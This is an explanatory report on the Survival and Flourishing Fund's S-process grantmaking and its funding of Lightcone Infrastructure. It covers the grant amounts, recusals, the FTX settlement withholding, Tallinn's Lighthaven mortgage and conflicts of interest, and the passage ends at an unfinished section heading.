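# Survival and Flourishing Fund support for Lightcone Infrastructure and LessWrong

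## What are Lightcone and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and how does a grant pass between them?

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs the discussion site LessWrong and other services for people who work on human reasoning and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly collects and evaluates grant applications for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. SFF recommends who should get money, and the donors then pay. It has recommended grants to Lightcone since at least 2021.

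### What Lightcone runs

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, but the site had gone quiet by 2017, when Oliver Habryka's team relaunched it. Habryka, Lightcone's chief executive, has led the work since then. In Lightcone's 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he reported that activity had grown four- to fivefold since 2017 on almost all measures, to about twice the old site's peak. Many of those measures were highest in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT brought many new readers to the site.

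The team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Habryka argues for its value by saying that in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn the field from public writing, but by 2020 many people could get started in it by spending twenty or thirty hours on the best posts. This is his own estimate, though he supports it with testimonials from researchers.

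In 2021 Lightcone began working on physical spaces. It bought a hotel property in Berkeley for $16.5 million, spent roughly $6 million on renovation and opened it as Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences, fellowships and visiting researchers. Lightcone also builds websites for other groups, including the one for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. SFF's tables for 2025 and 2026 list Lightcone's grants as "general support", so Lightcone can spend the money on any of these activities.

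Lightcone long operated under the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches workshops on reasoning, so its early grants appear under CFAR's name. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) still listed CFAR as the "receiving charity", the legal entity that takes the money, when it announced its grants for the second half of that year. By 2025 it listed Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. instead. Lightcone also receives grants for projects it sponsors, such as AI Lab Watch and John Wentworth's research in the 2025 round. A total of Lightcone's own funding therefore has to count grants made to CFAR on Lightcone's behalf, but not grants Lightcone received for sponsored projects.

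### Who runs SFF, and who pays

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, which had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded that charity, set up SFF with Tallinn's support.

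Money reaches grantees by more than one route. SFF has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity, and advises the foundation on where the money should go. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that develops SFF's software and handles its operations, pays some grants itself, including some to for-profit firms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, joined Tallinn as a funder in late 2023. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, and the 2026 table lists both him and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

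The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a list of recommendations. In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), SFF warns that some of them may never become grants if the funder finds them too hard to arrange. Funders can also support applicants that the process did not recommend.

### From application to recommendation

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The application form is also a request for a speculation grant, which is paid before the round ends. Only applicants who receive a speculation grant are guaranteed consideration. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, although an evaluator can occasionally add an applicant directly. The main 2026 round closed to applications on April 22, and SFF planned to announce recommendations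 in September and pay before the end of the year.

As of February 2025, about 40 people, whom SFF calls speculators, could make these early grants, with about $20 million between them. Habryka is one of them. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, if the round later recommends more than a speculator has already granted, SFF recommends only the difference. An applicant with a $50,000 speculation grant and a $200,000 recommendation would receive another $150,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the applicant gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

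SFF refills speculators' budgets according to how highly the round's evaluators later value their grants, so speculators have a reason to predict those valuations well. In SFF's own example, a speculator with $200,000 grants $50,000 of it. The evaluators judge that grant to be worth as much as 33,000 of the round's best-spent dollars. The total Tallinn chose for refills works out to three dollars for each of those, so the speculator receives $99,000 and ends with $249,000.

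SFF's managers can restrict speculation grants. In a conversation published as Austin Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka complained that SFF had blocked these grants to all advocacy organisations in the latest round, which he guessed had held up between $3 million and $10 million. He was planning a platform of his own at the time, so he was hardly a neutral witness, but if his account is right, the managers help shape the outcome alongside the evaluators and the funder.

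Next, each of SFF's evaluators, called recommenders, gives every application a marginal utility function. There were twelve recommenders in 2025. The function shows how much good one more dollar would do, given how much money the applicant already has. This amount normally falls as funding increases. The first $100,000 might keep a small organisation open, while the tenth $100,000 might pay for a project its staff consider optional.

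The recommenders then meet to argue about their curves. They choose topics by approval voting, with each person backing as many as they like, and revise their numbers until the last meeting, when the numbers become final. Recommenders do not judge applicants with whom they have a conflict of interest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the core of the process has not changed since 2021 except for the addition of a preliminary evaluation round. The workload has grown, however. SFF asks recommenders for about 30 hours, and the 2026 round had over 200 applications even after filtering, which leaves less than nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz says he regularly puts in more time than that, and that the process "was clearly breaking down" under the volume, though he still thinks well of it overall.

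The funder draws a curve for each recommender showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct the next dollar, just as recommenders draw curves for applicants. The software uses both sets of curves to give each recommender a share of the budget and allocate the money in turns. On each recommender's turn, money goes to the applicant they rate highest at that point, taking into account what others have already given. Everyone can see the result, change an input and run the software again.

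### An invented round

Suppose a journal and a laboratory apply, and two recommenders, Ana and Ben, score what each successive $10,000 would achieve. The real software uses much smaller steps.

| Recommender and applicant | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, journal | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana, laboratory | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, journal | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, laboratory | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

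The funder has $40,000 and scores the recommenders in the same way. It values letting Ana direct successive blocks of $10,000 at 9, 7, 3 and 2, and letting Ben direct them at 8, 6, 5 and 4. The four highest values are 9, 8, 7 and 6, so Ana and Ben each direct $20,000. Ana gives both her blocks to the journal and Ben gives both of his to the laboratory, so each applicant receives $20,000.

Suppose the funder considers adding another $20,000. The next two blocks on the funder's list, worth 5 and 4, are both Ben's. He already sees $20,000 going to the journal and thinks a third block there is worth only 1, so he gives everything to the laboratory. The laboratory ends with $40,000 and the journal stays at $20,000. If the funder instead kept to $40,000 but trusted Ana with three blocks and Ben with one, the journal would get $30,000 and the laboratory $10,000, even though the applicants are the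 same in all of these cases.

Habryka thinks this preview appeals to donors mainly because they can see where their money would go before they commit it. In his conversation with Chen, he gives another reason for having the funder decide last. A recommender might rank a good applicant low in the hope that somebody else will pay for it, and a funder who reads the reasoning can notice this and shift money away from that recommender. The funder can also adjust the final amounts directly. SFF has also published results from the same simulation. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists how the recommenders would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million, so that other donors could fund those grants.

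### Tracks, the average recommender and matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has divided its recommenders into three tracks since at least 2024 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). The Freedom Track is for work that protects individual liberty and self-government as AI spreads, the Fairness Track is for work against concentrated wealth and power, and the Main Track is for anything that serves humanity's long-term prospects. In 2025, the Main Track had six recommenders and the other two had three each.

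A track's name is only a partial guide to what its recommenders fund, because they can fund eligible applicants outside their own track. SFF expected the Freedom Track's recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million. About 95% of the funding recommended for Lightcone that year came from the Main Track.

A fourth column in the 2025 table belongs to the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the equally weighted average of everyone else's. An applicant's total is the sum of what the three tracks and this simulated participant recommend. In the invented round, averaging Ana's and Ben's scores would give the journal $30,000 and the laboratory $10,000, since Ana's indifference to the laboratory would lower its average. Turn-taking gave the laboratory twice as much because Ben wanted to fund it, even though Ana did not. SFF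 intends this effect. Its 2025 announcement describes a system that favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited to fund. A large recommendation can therefore reflect the enthusiasm of one or two recommenders whom the funder trusts a good deal, rather than that of the whole group.

Since 2025, an applicant can ask for part of its recommended funding as a matching pledge, which pays out in proportion to what the applicant raises from other donors. The applicant chooses a rate between $0.25 and $4 per outside dollar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an applicant that wants its first $35,000 as an ordinary grant and hopes to raise $50,000 at a rate of 2, which caps the pledge at $100,000. With a recommendation of $100,000, the applicant would get $35,000 outright and a pledge of $65,000. With a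 recommendation of $250,000, the pledge would reach its cap and the remaining $150,000 would be an ordinary grant. The applicant must raise the outside money by a deadline it has chosen, and donations from the round's own funders do not count.

Applicants who accept these terms get a better score. The software first calculates what each applicant would receive without matching, and how much good those sums would do according to the recommenders' curves. It then repeats the valuation, adding the outside dollars it attributes to each pledge. Dividing the second value by the first gives a "leverage multiplier", which scales up the applicant's curves before the final run. A lower matching rate gives a larger multiplier because each pledged dollar goes with more outside money. Lightcone chose 0.25 in 2025, the lowest rate on offer, so it had to raise four dollars elsewhere for every dollar of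 its pledge.

When matching donations, SFF counts those promised before its pledge existed, as long as the money arrives afterwards, and those from people who have never heard of the pledge. An organisation can therefore claim its full match even if the match brought in no new donors.

### Who built the software

According to SFF, Habryka and Critch together designed the process and software for speculation grants. Habryka told Chen that he "historically built the S-process", working closely with SFF, while SFF's website credits Critch as a co-developer of the method. In July 2026 Habryka launched a separate funding platform that uses the S-process and charges donors a fee. He wrote in the announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), that he and his team at Lightcone, with SFC, Critch and others, had been developing the software that SFF and a related programme, Lightspeed Grants, had used to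 distribute more than $100 million.

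## How much has Lightcone received through SFF, and how far does it depend on it?

SFF recommended about $13.2 million for Lightcone's own work between 2019 and 2026, and more than a quarter of that came in the 2026 round. The figures below are recommendations from SFF's list of grants, and Lightcone has received less.

| Round | Funder | Recommended | Of which matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
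| 2019, third quarter | SFF's donor-advised fund | $260,000 | |
| 2020, first half | SFF's donor-advised fund | $290,000 | |
| 2020, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $110,000 | |
| 2020, first half | Jed McCaleb | $30,000 | |
| 2021, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $1,055,000 | |
| 2021, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $380,000 | |
| 2021, second half | The Casey and Family Foundation | $500,000 | |
| 2022, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $1,000,000 | |
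| 2023, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $1,733,000 | |
| 2023, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $410,000 | |
| 2024, Initiative Committee (general support) | Jaan Tallinn | $1,720,000 | |
| 2024, Initiative Committee (chip controls) | Jaan Tallinn | $200,000 | |
| 2024, S-process | Jaan Tallinn | $513,500 | |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,311,000 | $650,000 |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $671,000 | $493,000 |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $3,011,000 | |
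| **Total** | | **$13,194,500** | **$1,143,000** |

In the first three rounds SFF listed the project as LessWrong. McCaleb, who funded part of the 2020 grant, is a cryptocurrency entrepreneur.

### What the total includes

The table leaves out projects that Lightcone only sponsors. In 2025 SFF recommended $1,197,000 for four of them: AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures, John Wentworth's research, and David Lorell's research. Searching that year's list for Lightcone as the receiving charity therefore gives a total of about $2.5 million, nearly double the amount for Lightcone itself. Sponsors commonly take a fee of 6% to 12%, but Lightcone charges these projects nothing, so their grants do not help cover its own costs.

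In 2024, Tallinn's money reached Lightcone through two channels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $513,500 in that year's S-process round, but Lightcone had already received $420,000 of this as a speculation grant, so the round added only $93,500. The other $1.92 million came through the Initiative Committee, which recommends grants for Tallinn to make outside the S-process. Of this, $200,000 was for prototypes of "flexHEGs", controls built into AI chips to govern how people use the chips.

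The committee's larger grant, $1.72 million, nearly matches the $1.7 million that Tallinn and SFC advanced for Lightcone's settlement with the estate of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. SFC also handles the committee's grants, so these may well be the same money, though SFF describes the grant as general support. If they are the same, the $13.2 million overstates what Lightcone has had to spend, because the $1.72 million went to the settlement and Tallinn is recovering $1.29 million by withholding half of later recommendations. Subtracting both sums leaves about $10.2 million, assuming every matching pledge and the whole 2026 recommendation are paid.

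SFF has also published two figures for the 2025 matching pledge. It gave the pledge as $500,000 in that year's announcement and as $650,000 in its current list, with a total of $1,311,000 in both. The $150,000 difference equals Lightcone's speculation grant, and SFF had awarded some speculation grants that year as matching pledges, so it probably moved this one into the matching column later. Lightcone's fundraising terms also fit the higher figure.

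### The funders Lightcone lost

SFF used to be one of Lightcone Infrastructure's three large funders. From 2020 to early 2023, Lightcone spent an average of about $2.3 million a year, excluding the construction of Lighthaven. SFF's recommendations from 2020 to 2022 averaged about $1.1 million a year, roughly half of that.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more once Lightcone began to expand. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone were $4.5 million in 2022 and $2.96 million in 2023, including an exit grant to ease the end of its support. Together they were more than twice what SFF recommended in those two years. The third large funder was the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm, which ceased to exist when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Lightcone later returned about half of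 what it had received from that fund.

Good Ventures then stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. In Lightcone's 2024 appeal, Habryka wrote that the foundation would no longer support "rationality community building", even if it was only a fraction of an organisation's work. He thought Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants at Open Philanthropy, later wrote that Good Ventures left the area before the staff had decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, or by how much. Rose's account supports Habryka's claim that the grants ended for reasons other than a poor evaluation, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy would have kept funding Lightcone at the same level.

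Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million. Individual donors helped keep it running through 2023. McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, each gave $1 million, together nearly as much as the $2.14 million that SFF recommended that year.

Few other institutions could replace the lost money. Lightcone had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's future, because Habryka helps manage it. Lightcone had also avoided a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, for the same reason. The Infrastructure Fund did give Lightcone a grant in 2025, but Habryka expected the fund's new leaders to worry more about being associated with Lightcone. Newer programmes run by AI companies and by ARIA, a British government research agency, pay for research but not for the websites and buildings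 researchers use.

### Two public appeals

By November 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure had about $200,000 in the bank and was asking the public for $3 million to cover the next twelve months. It expected to need about $2 million a year after that. The first year was more expensive because Lightcone had put off one of its annual $1 million interest payments on Lighthaven's mortgage and now had two to make.

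The appeal raised just over $2 million. That did not cover the deferred payment, so Lightcone prepared to borrow against a property it owns next to Lighthaven. In mid-2025, money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund allowed it to pay without borrowing. Lightcone would probably have survived without this money, since the property was worth about $1 million, but lenders were offering poor terms.

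According to its 2025 accounts, Lightcone spent $3.6 million running Lighthaven, including that year's interest, and earned $3.2 million from it, leaving $400,000 for donors to cover. LessWrong and the other projects used about $1.7 million, and the deferred interest took another $1 million. This brought net spending to $3.1 million, almost exactly what Lightcone received in donations that year. Most of its expenses were staff salaries.

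Customers paid for nearly nine-tenths of Lighthaven's costs in 2025, so donations mostly support LessWrong and the rest of the team's work. Lightcone's 2024 appeal had forecast that the campus would break even in 2025, with costs and revenue both at $2.6 million. Revenue was $600,000 higher than forecast, but costs were $1 million higher. The costs included about $300,000 in property tax, which Lightcone hopes to recover if it wins an exemption.

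The 2025 SFF recommendation of $1,311,000, equal to 42% of Lightcone's net spending that year, overstates SFF's importance. Nearly half was a matching pledge that depended on other donors. Tallinn was also paying only half of each recommendation while he recovered the settlement advance, so the part that did not require matching came to about $330,000, or 11% of net spending.

Lightcone appealed for donations again in December 2025, with less than a month's running costs in the bank. It wanted $3 million and needed about $2 million to carry on as before. If it raised only $1.4 million, it would have to mortgage the neighbouring property, which would add about $70,000 a year in interest. If it raised less than that, Habryka expected to close the organisation and begin selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a home for LessWrong's existing content, but doubted he would want to run the site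 on a much smaller budget.

SFF's matching pledge could do little to prevent this by itself. The withholding cut the match from 25 cents to 12.5 cents per outside dollar, so $2.6 million in donations would bring in $325,000 from SFF, and the $1.4 million Lightcone needed to survive would bring in $175,000. Lightcone's future that winter depended mainly on other donors, and Habryka described the organization as mostly funded by private individuals.

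It did stay open, and by autumn 2026 SFF had recommended more money for Lightcone than in any earlier round.

### Moskovitz and the 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its original estimate. The combined recommendation for Lightcone is $3,682,000, the largest in the round.

The $3,011,000 can safely be attributed to Moskovitz, although SFF's list does not directly label it as his. The entry names Tallinn and Moskovitz in that order, then gives $178,000 plus a $493,000 matching pledge, followed by $3,011,000. In the other entries, a second grant appears only where SFF names Moskovitz as well as Tallinn. Where it names only Tallinn, it lists a single grant, a matching pledge or both. Matching pledges always belong to the first amount.

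On this reading, the list contains about $29 million from Moskovitz across some 70 applications, and Lightcone gets about a tenth of it. The next-largest recommendation from his money is $1,723,000, for the Effective Institutions Project. Tallinn's recommendations total about $34 million, including pledges, and Lightcone gets 2% of that.

The difference may have arisen because Moskovitz and Tallinn trusted different recommenders, rather than because Moskovitz thinks more highly of Lightcone. Who gave first could also matter, since $3 million from one donor would leave the other less reason to give.

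It is still a striking change after Good Ventures' withdrawal. Moskovitz may have let the recommenders' scores settle the amount without forming his own view of Lightcone, but he is unlikely to have overlooked the largest recommendation made from his money. He has apparently become willing to fund Lightcone through SFF, whatever he thinks of its work on the rationality community. That does not mean Good Ventures has changed its policy. SFF's list names Moskovitz as the source but does not specify which entity will pay or the status of the payment.

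Lightcone estimated its ordinary needs for 2026 at about $2 million beyond what Lighthaven earns. If Moskovitz's grant arrives, it could pay for about a year and a half at that level. The settlement withholding is an arrangement with Tallinn and should not reduce the grant.

Moskovitz is one of the round's funders, so Lightcone cannot use his $3 million to claim Tallinn's $493,000 matching pledge and would still have a reason to ask the public for money. Claiming the full pledge would take nearly $2 million from other donors at the lowest matching rate and about $123,000 at the highest.

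### Tallinn's money and SFF's process

Until 2026, Lightcone's dependence on SFF was mostly dependence on Tallinn, who was the named funder for 89% of the money SFF had recommended for it. His share rises to 94% if it includes the early grants from SFF's donor-advised fund, since SFF began with his money. McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation supplied the remaining $530,000. Moskovitz's recommendation lowers Tallinn's share of the total to 69%, or 73% with the early grants.

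Tallinn does not need the S-process to support Lightcone. In 2024 the Initiative Committee recommended almost four times as much of his money for Lightcone as the S-process did. If SFF stopped holding rounds, he could keep giving through the committee or directly. If he stopped giving and the rounds continued, Lightcone would have to rely on SFF finding other donors. The only evidence that this could bring in millions of dollars is the 2026 round.

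Some of Lightcone's earned income also comes from organisations that SFF supports. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, paid about $1.2 million to use Lighthaven in 2025, more than a third of the campus's revenue. SFF recommended $639,000 for MATS in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025. The AI Futures Project, another SFF grantee, paid Lightcone about $100,000 for work on *AI 2027*. These organisations have other funders, so their payments can't be counted as SFF money, but a cut in SFF's grants could hurt Lightcone's customers as well as Lightcone itself. MATS is already moving to its own building, but Habryka still expected Lighthaven's revenue to rise slightly in 2026, because MATS had paid less per day than almost any other customer.

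Fees from Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new funding platform, could add another source of income, but the platform begins with some of the same donors. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund among its first funders. Their contributions are for other organisations' projects, so only the fees could help with Lightcone's costs. The platform has already decided its first grants and plans four rounds a year, but donors can leave at any time and do not have to commit money in advance, so Lightcone cannot be sure how much the fees will bring in.

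## Why has Lightcone been paid less than SFF's evaluators recommended?

Lightcone has received less than SFF recommended because Tallinn withholds half of each recommendation to recover most of the $1.7 million that he and SFC put up when Lightcone settled a lawsuit with FTX's bankruptcy estate. Recusals also reduce Lightcone's funding, but they do so by lowering the recommendation itself, because they stop some recommenders from funding Lightcone at all.

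### Recusals

In Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal, Habryka wrote that SFF had historically recused about half of its recommenders from funding Lightcone. He said that SFF is strict about conflicts of interest and that Lightcone's staff are friends with many of the people SFF tends to recruit.

Suppose a round has six recommenders who would each give Lightcone $200,000, and SFF recuses three of them. These numbers are invented, and a real round is much more complicated.

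| Invented case | Recommenders able to fund Lightcone | Each gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recusals | 6 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Three recused, the others give the same | 3 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Three recused, the others give more | 3 | $300,000 | $900,000 |

The total halves only if the remaining three stick to $200,000. They would probably give more, because the next dollar looks more valuable when fewer people are contributing. How much more depends on the share of the budget the funder lets them direct. The loss could exceed half if SFF recuses the recommenders who are keenest on Lightcone. SFF has recusals because Lightcone's friends are more likely than strangers to think well of it, and recusals hurt Lightcone for the same reason.

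According to one recommender's account of an earlier round, recommenders declared conflicts of interest and voted on them at their first meeting. Anyone with a conflict could not fund the applicant and stayed out of the discussion except to answer questions. This recommender thought recusals mattered less than people might expect, since money comes from whoever most wants to fund an applicant, and others often make up for the support lost to a recusal.

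Some of the 2025 results fit that view. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, were both on the Main Track. That track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, but the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000, so MIRI's total was higher than Lightcone's. Mowshowitz, who is on CFAR's board and has called himself conflicted about Lightcone, was on the Freedom Track. That track recommended $26,000 for Lightcone, while the Main Track recommended $1,245,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement does not list recusals, so other explanations are possible.

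SFF's rules on conflicts of interest are hard to find in its material on recent rounds. Neither its 2026 application page nor its 2025 announcement defines a conflict or states who makes the final decision about one. The application page explains that SFF draws up a list of candidates with its funders and invites recommenders from it, and that recommenders must at least skim every application that has won a speculation grant. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous.

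It is also unclear how recusals affect the Synthetic Mean Recommender, the simulated participant that averages everyone's scores. If SFF counts a recused recommender's score as zero, three recusals out of six would halve Lightcone's average. If SFF leaves recused recommenders out, the average might not fall.

A recused recommender may still have some influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't limit how much recommenders and funders talk outside the process, so a friend of Lightcone's could presumably still tell Tallinn what they think of it.

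### FTX's claim and the settlement

On May 13, 2024, FTX Trading, its sister firm Alameda Research and three related companies sued CFAR, Lightcone, the FTX Foundation and Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, which owns the Lighthaven property. PacerMonitor's court docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the suit as an attempt to recover fraudulent transfers within FTX's main bankruptcy case, number 22-11068.

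That legal term does not mean that Lightcone committed fraud. An estate can sometimes reclaim money that a company gave away while insolvent, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Charities are exposed to such claims because they usually give donors nothing of equal value in return.

An article copied on Longterm Wiki, an aggregator site, puts the claim at $4.9 million, though the amount is less certain than the claim's existence. According to the article, this consisted of a $2 million grant to CFAR in March 2022 and fourteen later transfers worth $2.9 million. FTX also objected to a separate $1 million deposit on the hotel that became Lighthaven, and described the deposit as an unrepaid loan.

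Lightcone settled for $1.7 million. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal, this was about half of what it had received from the Future Fund, and its legal fees were another 15%. That implies Lightcone had received about $3.4 million and spent about $500,000 on lawyers. The rest of the $4.9 million may have been for CFAR's own work.

Critics have focused on the hotel deposit and on reports that CFAR and Lightcone ignored repeated messages from the estate. One reader of the 2024 appeal asked if Lightcone had paid back "the loan you stole from FTX". Habryka replied that FTX had recovered the $1 million from the title company, which handles money during a property sale, and that Lightcone had never controlled it. This answers the charge that Lightcone kept the deposit. But his statement in the appeal that FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for Lighthaven is true only in the sense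 that the deposit went to someone else.

His answer does not address the unanswered messages. But Habryka did say that the legal defence had taken most of his energy for a year, so Lightcone was taking the claim seriously, whatever it told the estate.

### The withheld half

Tallinn expects to withhold half of each new recommendation until he has recovered $1.29 million of the $1.7 million advance. According to a footnote in Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal, the figure is lower than the full advance because of complications in the settlement negotiations and because Tallinn thought it was fairer. Lightcone keeps the other $410,000. Tallinn recovers the $1.29 million only from his own later gifts, so Lightcone would presumably owe nothing more if those gifts stopped.

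Lightcone therefore comes out ahead over the whole arrangement. But the money went to FTX, and the repayments use funds that Lightcone could have spent on its staff. If the withholding applied to the hypothetical round above, a recommendation of $600,000 would bring Lightcone $300,000 in cash, a quarter of what six unrecused recommenders would have given it. Habryka made a similar calculation for Lightcone's actual funding. Two of its three large funders had gone, and half of the third's money would go towards the settlement, so he very roughly estimated that Lightcone had a sixth of the funding it had in 2022.

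Withholding also applies to matching pledges, so $2.6 million in donations would bring Lightcone $325,000 (a 12.5% match) rather than $650,000 (25%). The other $325,000 would count towards the advance. A $1,000 donation would therefore bring Lightcone another $125 in cash and reduce the amount left to recover by $125. Habryka told donors in December 2025 that Lightcone would be very close to receiving its SFF recommendations in full if it met its fundraising target.

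Published figures do not show that Tallinn has recovered the advance. The table gives the most he could have withheld from S-process recommendations since 2024, assuming Lightcone claims both its matching pledges in full.

| Round | Recommended from Tallinn | Half |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $513,500 | $256,750 |
| 2025 | $1,311,000 | $655,500 |
| 2026 | $671,000 | $335,500 |
| **Total** | **$2,495,500** | **$1,247,750** |

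This is about $42,000 short of $1.29 million, and the actual gap may be larger. Lightcone had already received $420,000 of the 2024 recommendation as a speculation grant. If Tallinn withheld none of that, the gap would be about $252,000. He could instead have closed the $42,000 gap by withholding half of the $200,000 that the Initiative Committee recommended for Lightcone's work on chip controls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list gives recommendations before any withholding, so it doesn't show how much he withheld.

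The arrangement should not affect Moskovitz's $3,011,000, because Habryka described it as a limit on what Tallinn would donate. If it did apply to Moskovitz's money, half of his grant would more than cover the whole advance at once. Moskovitz's support could still delay the recovery by reducing Tallinn's recommendation, and therefore the amount Tallinn can withhold. That recommendation fell by almost half between 2025 and 2026, perhaps partly because Moskovitz was giving so much.

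### Tallinn's loan for Lighthaven

Tallinn is also Lighthaven's lender. In a reply to a reader of Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal, Habryka wrote that Tallinn provided its $20 million mortgage. That amount matches the hotel's $16.5 million price plus about $3.5 million from the mortgage for later work.

Lightcone spent $7 million to $8 million on the project beyond the purchase price, including about $1.2 million for the neighbouring property. Grants from SFF and Open Philanthropy supplied most of the last $3 million. Habryka believes Lighthaven would have been worth building even without FTX, but that nobody would have risked funding it if FTX had not been encouraging Lightcone to expand.

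Some accounts name the lender as Slimrock, a company Tallinn owns. Its role is unconfirmed, because Habryka's reply does not mention Slimrock and PacerMonitor's docket entries contain nothing about the mortgage.

The interest is about $1 million a year, or 5% of the loan. Lighthaven's revenue normally covers most of it, but donations covered the deferred payment in 2025, so donors' money has gone towards interest on Tallinn's loan. Some of that money may have been Tallinn's own, given through SFF. Lightcone paid about $2 million in interest in 2025, while that year's round was worth at most $655,500 to Lightcone after the withholding.

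This does not mean that Tallinn was profiting from his grants. In return for the interest, Lightcone has had the use of $20 million, and commercial lenders had offered it poor terms on a much smaller loan. Lightcone also negotiated a delay of several months when it could not afford a payment.

A more serious conflict is that Tallinn could lose money if Lightcone failed. Habryka estimated that Lighthaven might sell for only $15 million to a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel, though he thought $20 million was more reasonable. At the lower price, the lender could lose as much as $5 million. SFF recuses evaluators with a conflict, but Tallinn chooses how much to trust each recommender and can adjust the final amounts himself.

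Tallinn is entitled to do that with his own money, and there is little sign that he has used SFF to protect the loan. Only 2% of his recommended funding in 2026 was for Lightcone. The loan matters more to other donors, because Lightcone cites SFF's recommendations as evidence that its work is cost-effective. The 2024 appeal discussed the mortgage and its interest, but Habryka identified Tallinn as the lender only in the comments.

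### Lightcone as builder and grantmaker

Lightcone helped build the S-process, so it could in theory have designed the system to favour itself. A single enthusiastic recommender can be enough to win a grant, which suits an organisation with a few strong admirers. But this helps many other applicants too, and SFF and its funders choose who does the scoring. In 2025, SFF let recommenders publicly disown grants and marked the ones they objected to, and none of them disowned Lightcone's.

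Speculation grants are harder to check because SFF's 2025 announcement does not identify who made each one. Habryka can make these grants, and Lightcone received them in both 2024 and 2025. Nothing suggests that he approved Lightcone's, but SFF could remove the doubt by publishing the names or a rule against people approving grants to their own organizations.

Habryka has been stricter about programmes that Lightcone runs itself. Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that Lightcone managed from beginning to end, recommended $9.62 million in grants. At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund included these in the $21.29 million total for one of its own rounds. Lightcone did not apply to Lightspeed, because Habryka was uncomfortable with the bad incentives of building a system to fund his own organisation. He points out that each fund he helps run is one fewer that Lightcone can easily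 ask for money.

That argument has some force, because Lightspeed distributed almost as much as the rest of that SFF round and Lightcone gave up its chance at any of that money. Lightcone does apply to SFF, which uses software Lightcone helped build, but SFF has its own managers and recommenders. If Lightcone had applied to Lightspeed, it would have been running the process that judged its own application.

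Habryka's work for the Long-Term Future Fund, which took 10% to 20% of his time over five years, raised a similar problem. One reader of the 2024 appeal thought he was being too cautious by also avoiding the EA Infrastructure Fund, where he was not a manager. Habryka replied that Caleb Parikh was heavily involved in both funds, so if Parikh rejected Lightcone at one, Habryka could retaliate at the other by recommending less money for projects Parikh liked. That threat would be hard to rule out. Habryka called the conflict of interest about as strong as any he had seen.

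Even so, Habryka was still a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund when Lightcone accepted its 2025 grant from the Infrastructure Fund. That same year it took over the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh helps lead. There is no evidence that either decision influenced the other, but the grant involved the same conflict that had previously kept Lightcone from applying.

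## Is Lightcone a good use of the money?

There is fairly good evidence that LessWrong has helped people do useful work on AI risk, but much less about what Lightcone would do with additional money. New donations can only fund future work, and most praise for Lightcone concerns what it has already built.

### SFF's evaluators

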